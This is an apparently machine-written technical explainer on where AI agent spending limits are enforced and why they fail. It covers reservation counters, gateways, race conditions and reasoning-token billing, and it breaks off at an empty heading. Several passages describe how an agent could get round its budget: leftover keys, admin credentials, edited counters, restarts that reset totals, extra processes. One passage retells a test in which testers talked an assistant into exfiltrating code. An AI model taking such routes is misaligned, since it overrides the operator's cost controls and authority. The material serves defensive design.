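# Where AI Agent Spending Limits Are Enforced and How They Can Be Circumvented

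## What an agent's spend budget is and where a charge can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, many of which cost money. The model usually runs on another company's computers, and that company charges for every use. An agent may also pay for web searches, data, or machines to run code. A spend budget is the most that an agent and everything it starts may spend in total.

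A component can refuse a charge at several points between the agent's request for a service and the payment for it. These enforcement points differ in how early they act, how much of the spending passes through them and who can change them, so a $100 limit can be firm at one and little more than a reminder at another.

Suppose a company has a research agent write a survey of battery recycling and gives it $100 to spend over its lifetime. The agent calls a language model, pays for a search tool by the query, and rents a computer by the hour when it has data to process. It may also start sub-agents to do part of its work. Language model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens (what the agent sends) and output tokens (what the model writes back) have separate prices. Real prices vary and change often, but this example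 assumes that the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a search costs one cent, and the computer costs $2 an hour.

Microsoft, describing TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of an agent's run while the run is still going, gives the model bill as a sum over calls:

cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

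The number of calls is roughly the number of steps the agent takes in sequence times the number of sub-agents working in parallel. No single call has to look wrong for the sum to be large. Most agents send the whole conversation so far with every call, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. If each step of the research agent adds 2,000 tokens of search results and notes, the tenth call carries 20,000 input tokens and, with 500 tokens of output, costs $0.0675. The first hundred calls together cost about $31. The 181st takes the total past $100, and that call alone costs $1.09. (Discounts for repeated text, which many providers offer, would slow this down.)

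### The path of one charge

The earliest point where a charge can be stopped is the agent's own program, the ordinary code around the model. For the tenth call, this code assembles a request containing the text, the name of the model, and a limit on the length of the answer. Before sending it, the code can compare the agent's spending so far with $100 and refuse to continue. The exact price is unknown until the model has written its answer, but with a limit of 4,000 output tokens the call can cost at most $0.12. The program can set that amount aside before the call, which is called reservation, and replace it with the actual $0.0675 afterwards, which is called settlement.

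The request may then pass through a gateway, a server that checks the agent's requests and forwards them to paid services using an API key the agent does not hold. An API key is a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can spend from the account, so it matters whether the key is stored in the agent's program or only in the gateway. The gateway, too, can keep its own count and refuse the call.

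The provider's server checks the key, looks up the account, and can reject the request if the account has reached a cap. Otherwise the model runs and a meter counts the tokens. The company then owes money, and a later refusal doesn't cancel the charge. The response normally includes the token count, which the gateway and the agent's program use to determine how much to settle.

A billing system then prices the meter's readings and adds them up. Many budgets take their figures from this system, although it cannot stop a charge and its data lags behind usage. InfoQ (2026) reported that on Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost of the call appears in billing data a day later.

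The last enforcement point is the payment instrument, which can be a card, a prepaid balance or a digital wallet. When the company pays in advance, an empty balance can stop the next call, but when the provider bills at the end of the month, a declined card leaves the company owing money for work the model has already done.

The search tool and the rented computer are metered and billed separately, and their charges don't necessarily go through the same gateway. Unlike a model call, which is charged once, the computer costs $2 an hour until somebody turns it off. Refusing every new request from the research agent would not stop that charge, which adds up to $48 a day.

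*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of cost overruns in agent software, sorts existing defences into three layers: checks by the compiler before a program runs, software that tracks spending as it runs, and payment-aware intermediaries on the network. Its tests group a counter inside the agent's program with a gateway called LiteLLM, because both track cost at run time. This grouping works for comparing how they count, but it leaves out a difference that matters when an agent might interfere with the limit. An agent with access to its own code may be able to edit the counter, but that access does not extend to a gateway on a separate server.

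### Caps, alerts and other limits

People use the word "budget" for both hard caps and alerts. A hard cap blocks further spending at the limit, while an alert only notifies someone. If the research agent's $100 budget is an alert, the company gets an email when spending reaches $100, but the agent can keep spending.

Jowi Morales reported for Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke up to an $18,000 bill. An attacker had found a forgotten public API key and used it to send 60,000 requests, and the charges exceeded a $1,400 spending cap. No agent was at fault, but anyone who sets a budget and assumes it will block charges is in the same position.

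A rate limit caps how quickly an agent can make calls, but not its total spending. A limit of sixty calls a minute allows 86,400 calls a day, which would cost $5,832 at the price of the research agent's tenth call. Rate limits do give a person more time to notice the spending.

A step limit caps the number of actions in a run. Agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents) commonly offer one, including the popular LangGraph and CrewAI. But steps vary in price. For the research agent, a hundred calls cost $31 and two hundred cost $122, so doubling the step limit roughly quadruples the bill. Microsoft raises the same objection from its testing, where a task might loop three times or thirty and a single step with long reasoning can use thousands of tokens. In Khan's experiments, step limits used in place of a cap of about half a cent allowed overshoot (spending beyond the budget)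 of up to 1,395% of the cap. An operator can set a step limit low enough that even the most expensive steps fit the budget, but most runs would then stop early.

Limits also differ in whether they reset. A lifetime budget never resets, while a monthly budget of $100 allows $1,200 over a year. An agent that starts late on 31 January can spend $200 overnight, $100 before midnight and $100 after. Monthly caps suit a company that wants predictable invoices, but they fit a single task badly because its timing is unrelated to the calendar.

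A monthly cap on a key or a team can stop a runaway as well as any other cap if it compares an up-to-date count with the limit before each call. Microsoft argues that monthly caps cannot stop a runaway at all, because the total they act on is known only after the run that overspent has finished, but this is true only of caps that depend on the bill. Microsoft's comparison of products lists several gateways that enforce budgets in the path of the request. The objection is stronger on what a cap counts. A cap on a key adds together every run that uses the key, so one bad run can use up the allowance of all the others, and no single total covers a run that uses several keys.

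The strictest limit is a non-raisable budget, which the agent has no way to increase, reset or replace. The research agent must not be able to change its limit from $100 to $200 in a settings file or on a provider's web page, restart itself to reset its recorded spending to zero, or obtain a second budget, for instance by creating a new key with its own $100 limit. A person may still add money. But if a script approves every request for more, the agent can raise its budget by asking, so the budget is effectively raisable.

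### Three questions for every enforcement point

What a limit is worth depends on timing, coverage and control, and each gives a question to put to any enforcement point:

- Does it act before or after the cost arises?
- Which spending passes through it?
- Who can change it?

A check that runs before a call and reserves the most the call could cost prevents overspending, provided the estimate really is an upper bound. A check that runs after each call lets through one call too many, which is about a dollar for the research agent near the end of its budget. A check against day-old billing data lets through a day of spending. InfoQ gives the example of thieves who ran up a $14,000 bill with stolen keys. Amazon customers can set a budget to trigger automatic actions, such as cutting off access, but only after the budget figures refresh. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ estimated that the thieves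 could have spent the entire sum before the cut-off took effect. Teams that watch the log of calls can react within minutes, though log entries don't include prices.

Even a perfectly accurate counter can be useless if it doesn't cover every way the agent can spend money. If the research agent's gateway counts every model call to the fraction of a cent, but the agent rents its computer directly with a cloud login, the gateway might show $60 when the company owes $140. To prevent this, every route to a paid service must pass through the enforcement point, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. It depends on the whole set-up, including which credentials have been left accessible and what the network lets the agent reach, so nobody can establish it by examining the gateway alone.

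Whether a limit holds also depends on which credentials the agent can access. An ordinary key can only make paid calls, but an admin key or login can change limits or create new keys. If the agent can get an admin credential, it can change its own limit. It can also alter a spending counter stored in a file it can write to.

A limit that does well on two of the questions can still fail because of another. For example, an agent may have no way to change a card's fixed balance, but the card may still act too late to prevent a debt. A counter in the agent's program may act in time on every call, but the agent may be able to edit it.

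### Overruns without any attempt to evade

Budgets often fail even when nothing in the system is trying to get past them. Khan's catalog, published in June 2026, documents 63 confirmed incidents in 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and April 2026. An incident counts as confirmed if a user reported a reproducible cost overrun on GitHub, the site where such projects keep their code and bug reports, and Khan could quote the report. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because a fault made compaction, the step that condenses a long conversation, run in a loop. In another project, a component that only observed the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. One user's loss of about $2,150 was the largest and dominates the catalog's total.

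Khan began with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and that either offered some cost limit or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. He then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases where maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

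A second person coded the entries again without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But that figure measures agreement on whether each entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. It doesn't cover the split into 63, 28, 14 and 5, which is Khan's own coarser grouping and can't be reproduced by any simple filter on those labels. The raters also had the most trouble telling an unfixed bug from a feature request, which is close to the distinction between an incident and a wish. It seems safer to rely on the 110 documented entries as a body of evidence than on the exact figure of 63.

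Retry loops are the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries. Poor visibility of costs accounts for 22, growing conversations for 13, growing storage for 13, the lack of a budget feature for 12, and handing work to sub-agents for 11. Settings that a framework silently dropped on the way to the provider account for 6, and images or other media that inflated the token count account for another 6. These counts cover all the entries, not just the confirmed incidents, and the two raters agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.44). Khan calls the grouping exploratory. He also writes that the failure recorded most often is a well-meant check that goes wrong when several agents run at once, but his counts do not support this.

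The same kinds of overrun recur in the catalog across projects that different people built independently. Khan acknowledges that the catalog cannot show how common overruns are, because he chose projects partly for having them and private trackers and closed products are absent. To see how much the selection mattered, he took 20 more projects by popularity alone and found candidate cases in 12 of them. Only one person coded that sample, and the result measures how many projects had any such report, not how many runs overspend. The increase from 25 entries in 2024 to 52 in 2025 does not show that the problem is getting worse, since the number of projects and users was also growing.

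Khan found no entry in which anyone prevented an overrun before some user had paid for it. People seldom file a report about a limit that worked, so a search of bug reports would produce this result anyway. The speed of the repairs is more informative. Developers fixed several of the bugs within a day or two, so the faults were not hard to correct once somebody had lost money.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security arm, describes a much larger loss. As retold in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a second-hand account on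 a company blog, adds that the agent met a corrupted value in a ledger, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it.

Fifty thousand dollars over 15,000 calls averages about $3.33 a call, at four calls a second or more. At that rate, an agent would spend the research agent's $100 in about 30 calls, or seven seconds. A check that lagged by one minute would let through about $830, and an alert based on the next day's billing data would arrive after the agent had spent the whole $50,000.

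A budget check can run at the right time and still miscount spending. Microsoft's test bench ran a research agent and a summarizing agent as separate processes under one $2 budget. Each process kept its own count from zero and checked it against the full $2, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The system had also passed all its tests. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger. Even with a shared count, two sub-agents can both read that $5 remains, each approve a $4 call, and together exceed the budget by $3.

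### Careless agents and agents that look for a way round

The accounting agent was careless. According to the published accounts, it repeated the same sort of action over the same route, so a hard cap on that route with an up-to-date count would have stopped it. Stopping a careless agent depends on counting every call from every process and checking the cap before the next call goes out.

An agent that looks for a way around the limit tests coverage and control, even if it intends no harm. An agent told to finish a survey may treat a refusal for lack of funds as an error to work around, just as it would try a second search engine if the first were down. It might then use a key that someone left in a configuration file, or hand the work to a service that another account pays for. The counter would still be correct and show exactly $100, because these charges would bypass it.

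Mandiant's findings suggest that this worry is more than theoretical, although none of them involves an agent evading its own budget. The report describes human attackers who use automated registration and pooled accounts to get past billing constraints on commercial AI platforms. An agent with the same tools could take the same steps. In one of Mandiant's security tests, according to Help Net Security, testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized exercise and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository. The assistant copied sensitive code there, and the company's list of permitted destinations did not prevent this because GitHub was on it. A spending control that checks where a request goes but not whose credential it carries would have the same weakness.

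The two kinds of agent test different things, but the same flaw can cause both tests to fail. With two well-behaved agents, the separate counters in Microsoft's bench exposed the operator to an extra $2 of spending. An agent free to start more processes could have spent another $2 through each one.

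## Limits kept inside the agent's own program

### Telling the model its budget

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to state the budget in its instructions, for example, "You have $100 for this survey." No code enforces this limit, so it holds only if the model accurately estimates what its remaining work will cost and stops in time.

Anthropic offers a version of this as a product feature, described in *Task budgets*. A developer gives a Claude model a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, and Anthropic's server repeatedly inserts a countdown into the conversation so the model can pace itself and finish with a summary. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. If the budget is clearly too small, Claude may decline the task or hand in only part of it.

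The countdown is also a poor measure of money. It counts each token once, when the model first reads or writes it, but the provider charges for the whole conversation on every call. In Anthropic's own three-call example, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens while the developer pays for about 20,800 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The gap widens as the conversation grows. By its hundredth call, the research agent would have used up roughly 200,000 tokens of such a countdown, and the company would have paid for more than 10 million. (Discounts for repeated text narrow the gap in dollars.)

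Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents can predict their own spending. They let an agent work through a task without a budget and recorded the cost of every turn. They then showed the same model the record up to a given turn, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range, or with "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within a stated budget. Because they asked afterwards, the predictions did not add to the cost being predicted.

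They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer
- SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs from GitHub
- Warehouse, a simulated business with limits on money, time and storage space

Each model did 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it did 64.

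Skill at the tasks was only loosely related to skill at predicting their cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it isn't clear which two measures they correlated. Their introduction pairs task success with how often the predicted range contained the true cost, while their results section pairs it with how well the model judged whether the task could still succeed. Calculated from their published table, the correlation is about 0.45 for either pairing, but only 15 combinations of model and environment have a success rate, too few for a precise estimate. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most tasks (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

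The direction of the errors matters more for a budget. In all 20 combinations, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and that rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth. An agent that relied on such forecasts would keep starting work it could not finish within budget. Newer models may do better. After training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a Sokoban puzzle was still solvable within budget with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. But even after further training, the cost ranges it predicted contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

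The forecasts are good enough to save some money. Lin and colleagues calculated that if a program had ended each run when the model first forecast that the task was impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Because the program ends the runs, the experiment does not show that a model would stop by itself, and even an agent that forecasts its costs perfectly can keep spending.

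### Reserving the most a call could cost

A counter in the agent's program does not need the model's cooperation. The program keeps a balance, which starts at the full budget, and follows the same steps for every paid call:

1. Work out the most the call could cost. This is an upper bound on the input tokens times the input price, plus the limit on output tokens times the output price.
2. If this amount is more than the balance, refuse the call.
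3. Otherwise, subtract it from the balance. This is the reservation.
4. Make the call.
5. Read the actual charge from the response and add the unused part of the reservation back to the balance. This is settlement.

The reservation for the research agent's tenth call lowers the balance from $99.6625 to $99.5425, and settlement raises it to $99.5950. If a call fails, Khan's program treats the whole reservation as spent, which can waste some of the budget but cannot push spending over it.

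Checking a call's maximum cost before making it prevents overspending at the end of the budget. After 180 calls, the research agent has $0.91 left of its $100 budget, and the next call could cost up to $1.15, so the program blocks it. A program that added up costs only after each call would have allowed it and spent a total of $100.18.

Khan states the guarantee as a chain of two inequalities:

sum of charges ≤ sum of reservations ≤ budget

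The left-hand side holds because no charge is larger than its own reservation, and the right-hand side because the program refuses any reservation that the balance can't cover. Settlement complicates this a little, because it frees money that can then back another reservation. The research agent's 180 reservations add up to $108.54, more than its budget. The chain is correct only if each reservation counts without the part that settlement returned. It is easier to follow what stays constant:

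balance + open reservations + settled charges = budget

Since the balance never falls below zero, the charges can never add up to more than the budget.

### What the bound depends on

The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on assumptions about the provider, and the program cannot check most of them:

- **Input estimates.** The program never estimates fewer input tokens than the provider charges for.
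- **Output caps.** The provider never charges for more output tokens than the request allowed.
- **Reported usage.** The charge that the program reads from the response is never lower than the real one.
- **Stable prices.** The provider's prices stay the same as those in the program throughout the run.

(Khan adds a technical condition, that the amounts are small enough for the computer's integers.)

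The program can estimate the maximum number of input tokens by counting the bytes in the request, because a token normally covers at least one byte. But providers sometimes add text of their own after the request arrives, for instance when they expand the descriptions of an agent's tools. Khan's estimator for Anthropic's models therefore doubles the byte count. The worst undercount he observed was by a factor of 1.88, so doubling leaves only a small margin. He also tried a Python version with a cruder estimate, which reserved money before each call but reserved too little. It spent 168% of its cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on a Llama model.

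Reported usage can also be missing or wrong, as Khan found in four bug reports about Pydantic AI, an agent framework. If a program cancels a response while the model is still writing it, the final usage count may never arrive. Khan simulated providers that underreport costs, using 1,000 pairs of reservations and costs from real calls. With accurate reports, none of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half of the real cost, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the average overshoot was 13.9% of the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 137.9%.

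Correcting the counter against the real bill every three calls reduced this last case to 593 sessions and an average of 22.9%. But that remedy needs up-to-date billing data, and on Amazon's cloud the cost of a call can take a day to appear. The program could also skip settlement and treat every reservation as the final cost. Wrong usage reports would then do no harm, but the budget would run out several times faster than necessary.

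### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models reason at length before they answer. The provider charges for this reasoning as output, even though the developer may see only a summary or nothing. Khan puts the hidden part at 5 to 50 times the visible text. He concludes that the assumption about output caps does not hold for reasoning models, because the limit in the request does not cover the hidden tokens.

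According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the current limit on output covers reasoning, visible text and formatting tokens together. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its limit as a hard cap on thinking and answer combined. An older OpenAI limit caused confusion. In the forum post *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty, an OpenAI employee, explained that the company introduced a new setting with its o1 models because it now generated, and charged for, more tokens than it returned, and some developers' programs had assumed that these numbers were the same.

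A program that measures output by the length of the answer will undercount, because the provider also charges for thinking tokens. In one of Anthropic's examples, 312 of the 348 output tokens charged are thinking, so the program would record only about a tenth of the output. It has to use the total from the usage report instead.

Settings that control how much a model thinks are not safe substitutes for the output limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget as a target rather than a strict cap, and in some uses the budget can be larger than the output limit. Effort levels, which replace that budget on newer Claude models, are also guidance. Khan, however, recommends these settings as the main protection for reasoning models and describes them as caps that the provider enforces. OpenAI also has a "pro" mode that does extra work behind the scenes, and it charges for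 all of that work. A developer who uses this mode should check that the output limit covers the extra work before relying on that limit in a reservation.

So the bound can still hold when reasoning is hidden, but the reservations must be much larger. OpenAI advises developers to start with room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. With that limit, the research agent's tenth call would need a reservation of $0.435 instead of $0.12. With a lower limit, the model may use all the tokens on reasoning, and the company then pays for a response that contains no answer. The limit also applies to a single request, so an agent that thinks, uses a tool and thinks again makes several requests and needs a reservation for each.

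### Checking before the call or after it

Khan built a reservation counter as a library called Token Budgets and compared it with five existing mechanisms. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in a retry loop modelled on a bug report about LangGraph, with 30 runs per mechanism and a cap of $0.02. All five existing mechanisms exceeded the cap in every run, while the reservation counter never did.

Three of the five were the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which don't track spending. The other two, a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph and the LiteLLM gateway, did track it. But in Khan's set-up they updated the total only after each call returned, so the call that crossed the cap had already happened.

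The 30-out-of-30 results are weak evidence because Khan ran the model at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in its choice of words. Each mechanism therefore ran nearly the same conversation 30 times, and he advises readers to treat the 30 runs as one observation. He has better evidence for the reservation counter from 160 runs on two models at temperatures from 0 to 1, in which it never exceeded its cap or refused a call by mistake. The main difference between the mechanisms needs little statistical support, because a check that runs after a call cannot refuse that call.

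A smaller test, with a cap of $0.0054 and ten runs for each combination, shows the other side of reserving. The figures are average spending as a share of the cap:

| Mechanism | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-tracking add-on, checks after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM gateway, checks after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets, reserves before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

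With Claude Haiku 4.5, the reservation counter blocked the first call because the call's estimated cost exceeded the entire budget, so the agent stayed within budget but did no work. A reservation counter needs a budget several times larger than the most expensive single call, or the agent may never start.

### Three workers and one balance

A counter that works for one agent can fail when several workers share it. Khan tested this with three workers that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The cap was 60 thousandths of a cent. Each call actually cost 23 thousandths, and the program estimated 31.

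The faulty version checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. It used a common Python tool, asyncio, which runs several tasks in one program by switching to another task whenever one has to wait. The run went like this:

1. The first worker checks the total. Nothing has been spent, and 31 fits within 60, so the worker sends its call and waits for the model.
2. The program switches to the second worker. The recorded total is still zero, because the first call has not returned, so this check passes too.
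3. The third worker's check passes for the same reason.
4. The three answers come back, and the recorded total rises to 23, then 46, then 69.

Each check was correct for the total it read, but other workers acted on an outdated total during the delay between checking and recording. This fault, called a race condition, occurred in all 30 runs, and each time the workers spent 69 units against a cap of 60.

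To prevent the race, the program must check the balance and subtract the reservation as one step that no other worker can interrupt. A lock does this by letting only one worker use the balance at a time. In the locked version, the first worker reserves 31 units and leaves 29. The other two need 31 each, so the program refuses both. This version spent 23 units in every run, which was within the limit. The worker can release the lock before it calls the model, so the others don't have to wait for the model's answer. A lock around the check alone would not help, because the next worker could still check the balance before the first subtracts its reservation.

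The locked version was safe but left budget unused. It allowed only one call, although two would have cost 46 units and fitted within the cap. Once the first call had settled, the balance rose to 37, enough for another reservation of 31. A program that made refused workers wait and try again would have used more of the budget.

The race is easy to miss in testing. Khan repeated the experiment with caps of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units, and the faulty code overshot only when three calls cost more than the cap, so a test at 100 units would not have revealed the fault. The possible overshoot grows with the number of workers. Fifty workers that all checked the budget before the first answer came back could spend 1,150 units against a cap of 60.

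### What Rust's ownership rules add

Khan wrote his library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In his library, a budget is a value that code cannot copy. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one. Once code passes a budget to a worker, that code can no longer use it. A program that tries to use it anyway does not compile, so it never runs.

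He translated the race into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them. In the first version, two workers received the same budget. In the second, the program tried to copy the budget. In the third, the parent kept using a budget it had already divided.

Rust protects against a programmer's mistake, but it does not make the cap itself any stronger. The cap is still a subtraction done at run time, and it depends on the same assumptions about estimates, usage reports and prices. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimator did just as well, with no overshoot in 30 runs. With three workers, the locked Python version also matched Rust. Khan himself says Rust's advantage is that nobody has to remember the lock, which is a fair claim because handing work to sub-agents is a recurring cause in his catalog of overruns.

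Not many developers can use the protection yet, because none of the frameworks in Khan's catalog is written in Rust. It also has gaps. Code that can call the function for creating budgets can create a new budget, so Khan allows only a short list of files to call it. Outside libraries can contain code that the compiler doesn't check as strictly. A budget exists within one process, so two processes that each create a $2 budget can spend $4 in total, as happened on Microsoft's test bench.

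### The price of reserving too much

Estimates have to be high to be safe, so Khan's library by default reserves about 4 to 6 times what calls cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations pulled up the mean. An adaptive version of the estimator lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the input with the model's real tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, brought reservations down to 1.0–1.1 times the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds before each call. That delay would add three to five minutes to the research agent's 180 calls.

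Settlement returns the excess, so over-reserving affects a single agent only near the end of its budget. If the research agent always reserved six times the real cost, it would stop after 175 calls with $6.29 unspent, a small amount to give up for a firm limit. More money is tied up when many calls are open at once, because their reservations all come out of the balance together. At the same ratio, ten sub-agents each making a $1 call would reserve $60 for calls that cost $10 in total.

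Khan also connected his library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 small tasks with a cap of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the program blocked the other 18. At the average cost per task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more. Khan considers the excess reserved for each call a real expense for companies that pay their provider in advance. He estimates that 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each require $3,000 of reservations. This seems too high for most companies, since each reservation lasts only as long as its call and the sessions would rarely all run at once.

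### Restarts and spending outside the program

Docker, best known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, includes budgets in its agent software. According to Docker's *Budget*, a developer can set a limit on a session's money, tokens or working time, which all its agents share. There is no budget unless the developer sets one. The software checks the limit between turns, so spending can exceed it by the cost of the turn in progress. In the sample message for a stopped run, the agent has used $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget.

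These counters exist only in the program's memory. Docker warns that they reset to zero if the server restarts, even when the agent resumes an old conversation with its stored cost totals. An agent with a $100 limit and $95 of recorded spending could therefore resume with another $100 to spend. A new session also gets a fresh allowance. Docker describes the budget as a ceiling for one session. Treating it as a lifetime budget is dangerous, especially where another program restarts the agent automatically after every crash, because ten restarts could raise a $100 limit to $1,100.

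To enforce a lifetime budget, the program must store the balance in a file or database so that it survives a restart. It must also save each reservation there before making the call. Otherwise, a crash between the call and the save can leave the provider's charge unrecorded.

Docker's software does not count all spending. It counts calls to a model without a listed price as zero towards the monetary limit, though it shows a warning and the developer can enter a price by hand. Agents that run in an external program, which Docker calls a harness, bypass its budget checks entirely.

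How well a counter limits an agent depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only search the web and take notes can't change the balance, because it produces text and the surrounding program controls which calls are made. A coding agent usually has a shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer, and with the wrong file permissions it could use the shell to change the budget or the saved balance. Docker's message includes the exact setting to raise, which is useful to the developer and harmless as long as the agent can't write to the file containing that setting.

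A coding agent can also spend money during ordinary work without the counter recording it. The agent writes and runs programs, and some of them, such as a test suite for a chatbot, call AI models. If such a program finds the company's API key on the machine, its calls bypass the counter. Rust's compiler can't prevent this because it checks only the agent's own program. Khan does not offer his library as a defence against hostile code, and he notes that callers outside the protected program can always bypass such limits. To prevent these calls, the company has to keep the provider's key off any machine where the agent can run code.

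## Limits enforced by a gateway between the agent and paid services

When the provider's key is stored on a gateway, the company gives the agent a separate credential to identify itself, which works only at the gateway. The gateway then uses the provider's key to make the paid calls.

### One request through the gateway

The research agent's fiftieth call has 100,000 input tokens and produces 500 output tokens. With a gateway in between, the call goes like this:

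1. The gateway checks the agent's credential to establish who is calling.
2. It looks up that caller's budget and spending so far, which is $7.72 of $100.
3. It reads the model's name from the request and finds the price. If the gateway makes reservations, it sets aside $0.36, the most this call could cost.
4. If the budget can't cover the call, the gateway returns an error. Otherwise it replaces the agent's credential with the provider's key and forwards the request.
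5. It passes the answer back and reads the token count that comes with it.
6. It prices those tokens at $0.31 and raises the recorded spending to $8.03.

PayPal runs a gateway like this for more than 12,000 developers and about 200 billion tokens a day. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway adds a median of 4 milliseconds to a request in a benchmark with a simulated provider, so speed is no reason to avoid using a gateway. It checks the budget before it forwards a request, but calculates the price only when the response ends.

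*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, using a stricter order of steps. Its gateway reserves the full cost of each call and saves the reservation and the intended call before sending anything. It releases the result to the agent only after settlement and a final check. If the gateway crashes during a call, the saved record shows that a charge may be outstanding.

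### Why the key and the network matter more than the counter

Like a counter in the agent's program, a gateway misses any call that the agent makes with a provider key left on its machine.

Anthropic says that its Claude apps gateway, which companies run between Claude Code and their model provider, doesn't ensure that all model calls pass through it. A developer with a separate credential can still call the provider directly. Anthropic therefore suggests blocking network traffic to its API from everywhere except the gateway.

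Both precautions are necessary. Keeping the provider's key on the gateway does not help if the agent finds another key, so a network rule is needed to stop the agent from using it. But a rule that blocks only one provider's address leaves all the others reachable. It is safer to let the agent's machine reach only the gateway and a short list of other addresses, though agents often need the web. Even Anthropic's narrower rule breaks a safety check that Claude Code runs before it fetches a web page, unless the company turns that check off.

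Automated pipelines with no developer present can't use the Claude apps gateway, because signing in requires a person with a browser. Anthropic tells companies to connect such pipelines directly to the provider, so the gateway's spending caps don't apply to them, even though they are among the agents that people watch least. A company that uses this gateway needs another limit for these pipelines, such as a cap at the provider.

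### Four designs compared

The table compares the gateways documented in Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's guide to the Claude apps gateway, Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* and LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*.

| Gateway | What identifies the spender | What it checks before a call | Where prices come from | If it can't read the budget or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | A label in the request, or a verified user ID | Past spending | Known model prices | Not documented |
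| Anthropic's Claude apps gateway | The signed-in developer | Past spending | The company's own rates, then list prices, then a default rate | Allows the call, unless set to refuse |
| Redpanda | The agent's registered name | Past spending | Built-in list, which the company can override | Allows the call |
| LiteLLM | A key, user, team, agent session or tag | Past spending plus reservations | Built-in list, which the company can override | Can use an outdated count, unless set to refuse |

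LiteLLM is the only one of the four that documents reservations and lifetime budgets. Reservations are on by default, but they were off in the set-up where Khan saw it overshoot. A company gets a lifetime budget by leaving out the reset period. The other three reset their budgets on a schedule, such as daily, weekly or monthly, so a company can't directly set the research agent's $100 lifetime budget in any of them.

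A spending limit set for a group may apply to each member separately rather than to the group's total. Group caps in the Claude apps gateway work this way, and so does Redpanda's default budget. With a default budget of $100 a month, ten agents can spend $1,000 a month in total.

All four gateways estimate costs from a price list, so a wrong price makes the budget wrong by the same proportion. Some prices also depend on the service tier or the length of the input. Redpanda checks the provider's response for whether a call used a faster or cheaper tier, and applies a higher rate to very long inputs on models priced that way. Anthropic's gateway can also apply a higher rate to long prompts for Claude Haiku 5.5, but only from version 2.1.293, so a company on an older version would underestimate the cost of those calls.

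A gateway may not yet have a price for a new model. Cloudflare's limits cover only models with known prices. If Anthropic's gateway can't identify a model, it assumes a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so no unrecognized model is treated as free. This estimate will be too low if the model costs more. Allowing only models with a listed price avoids the problem.

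### Binding a budget to an identity

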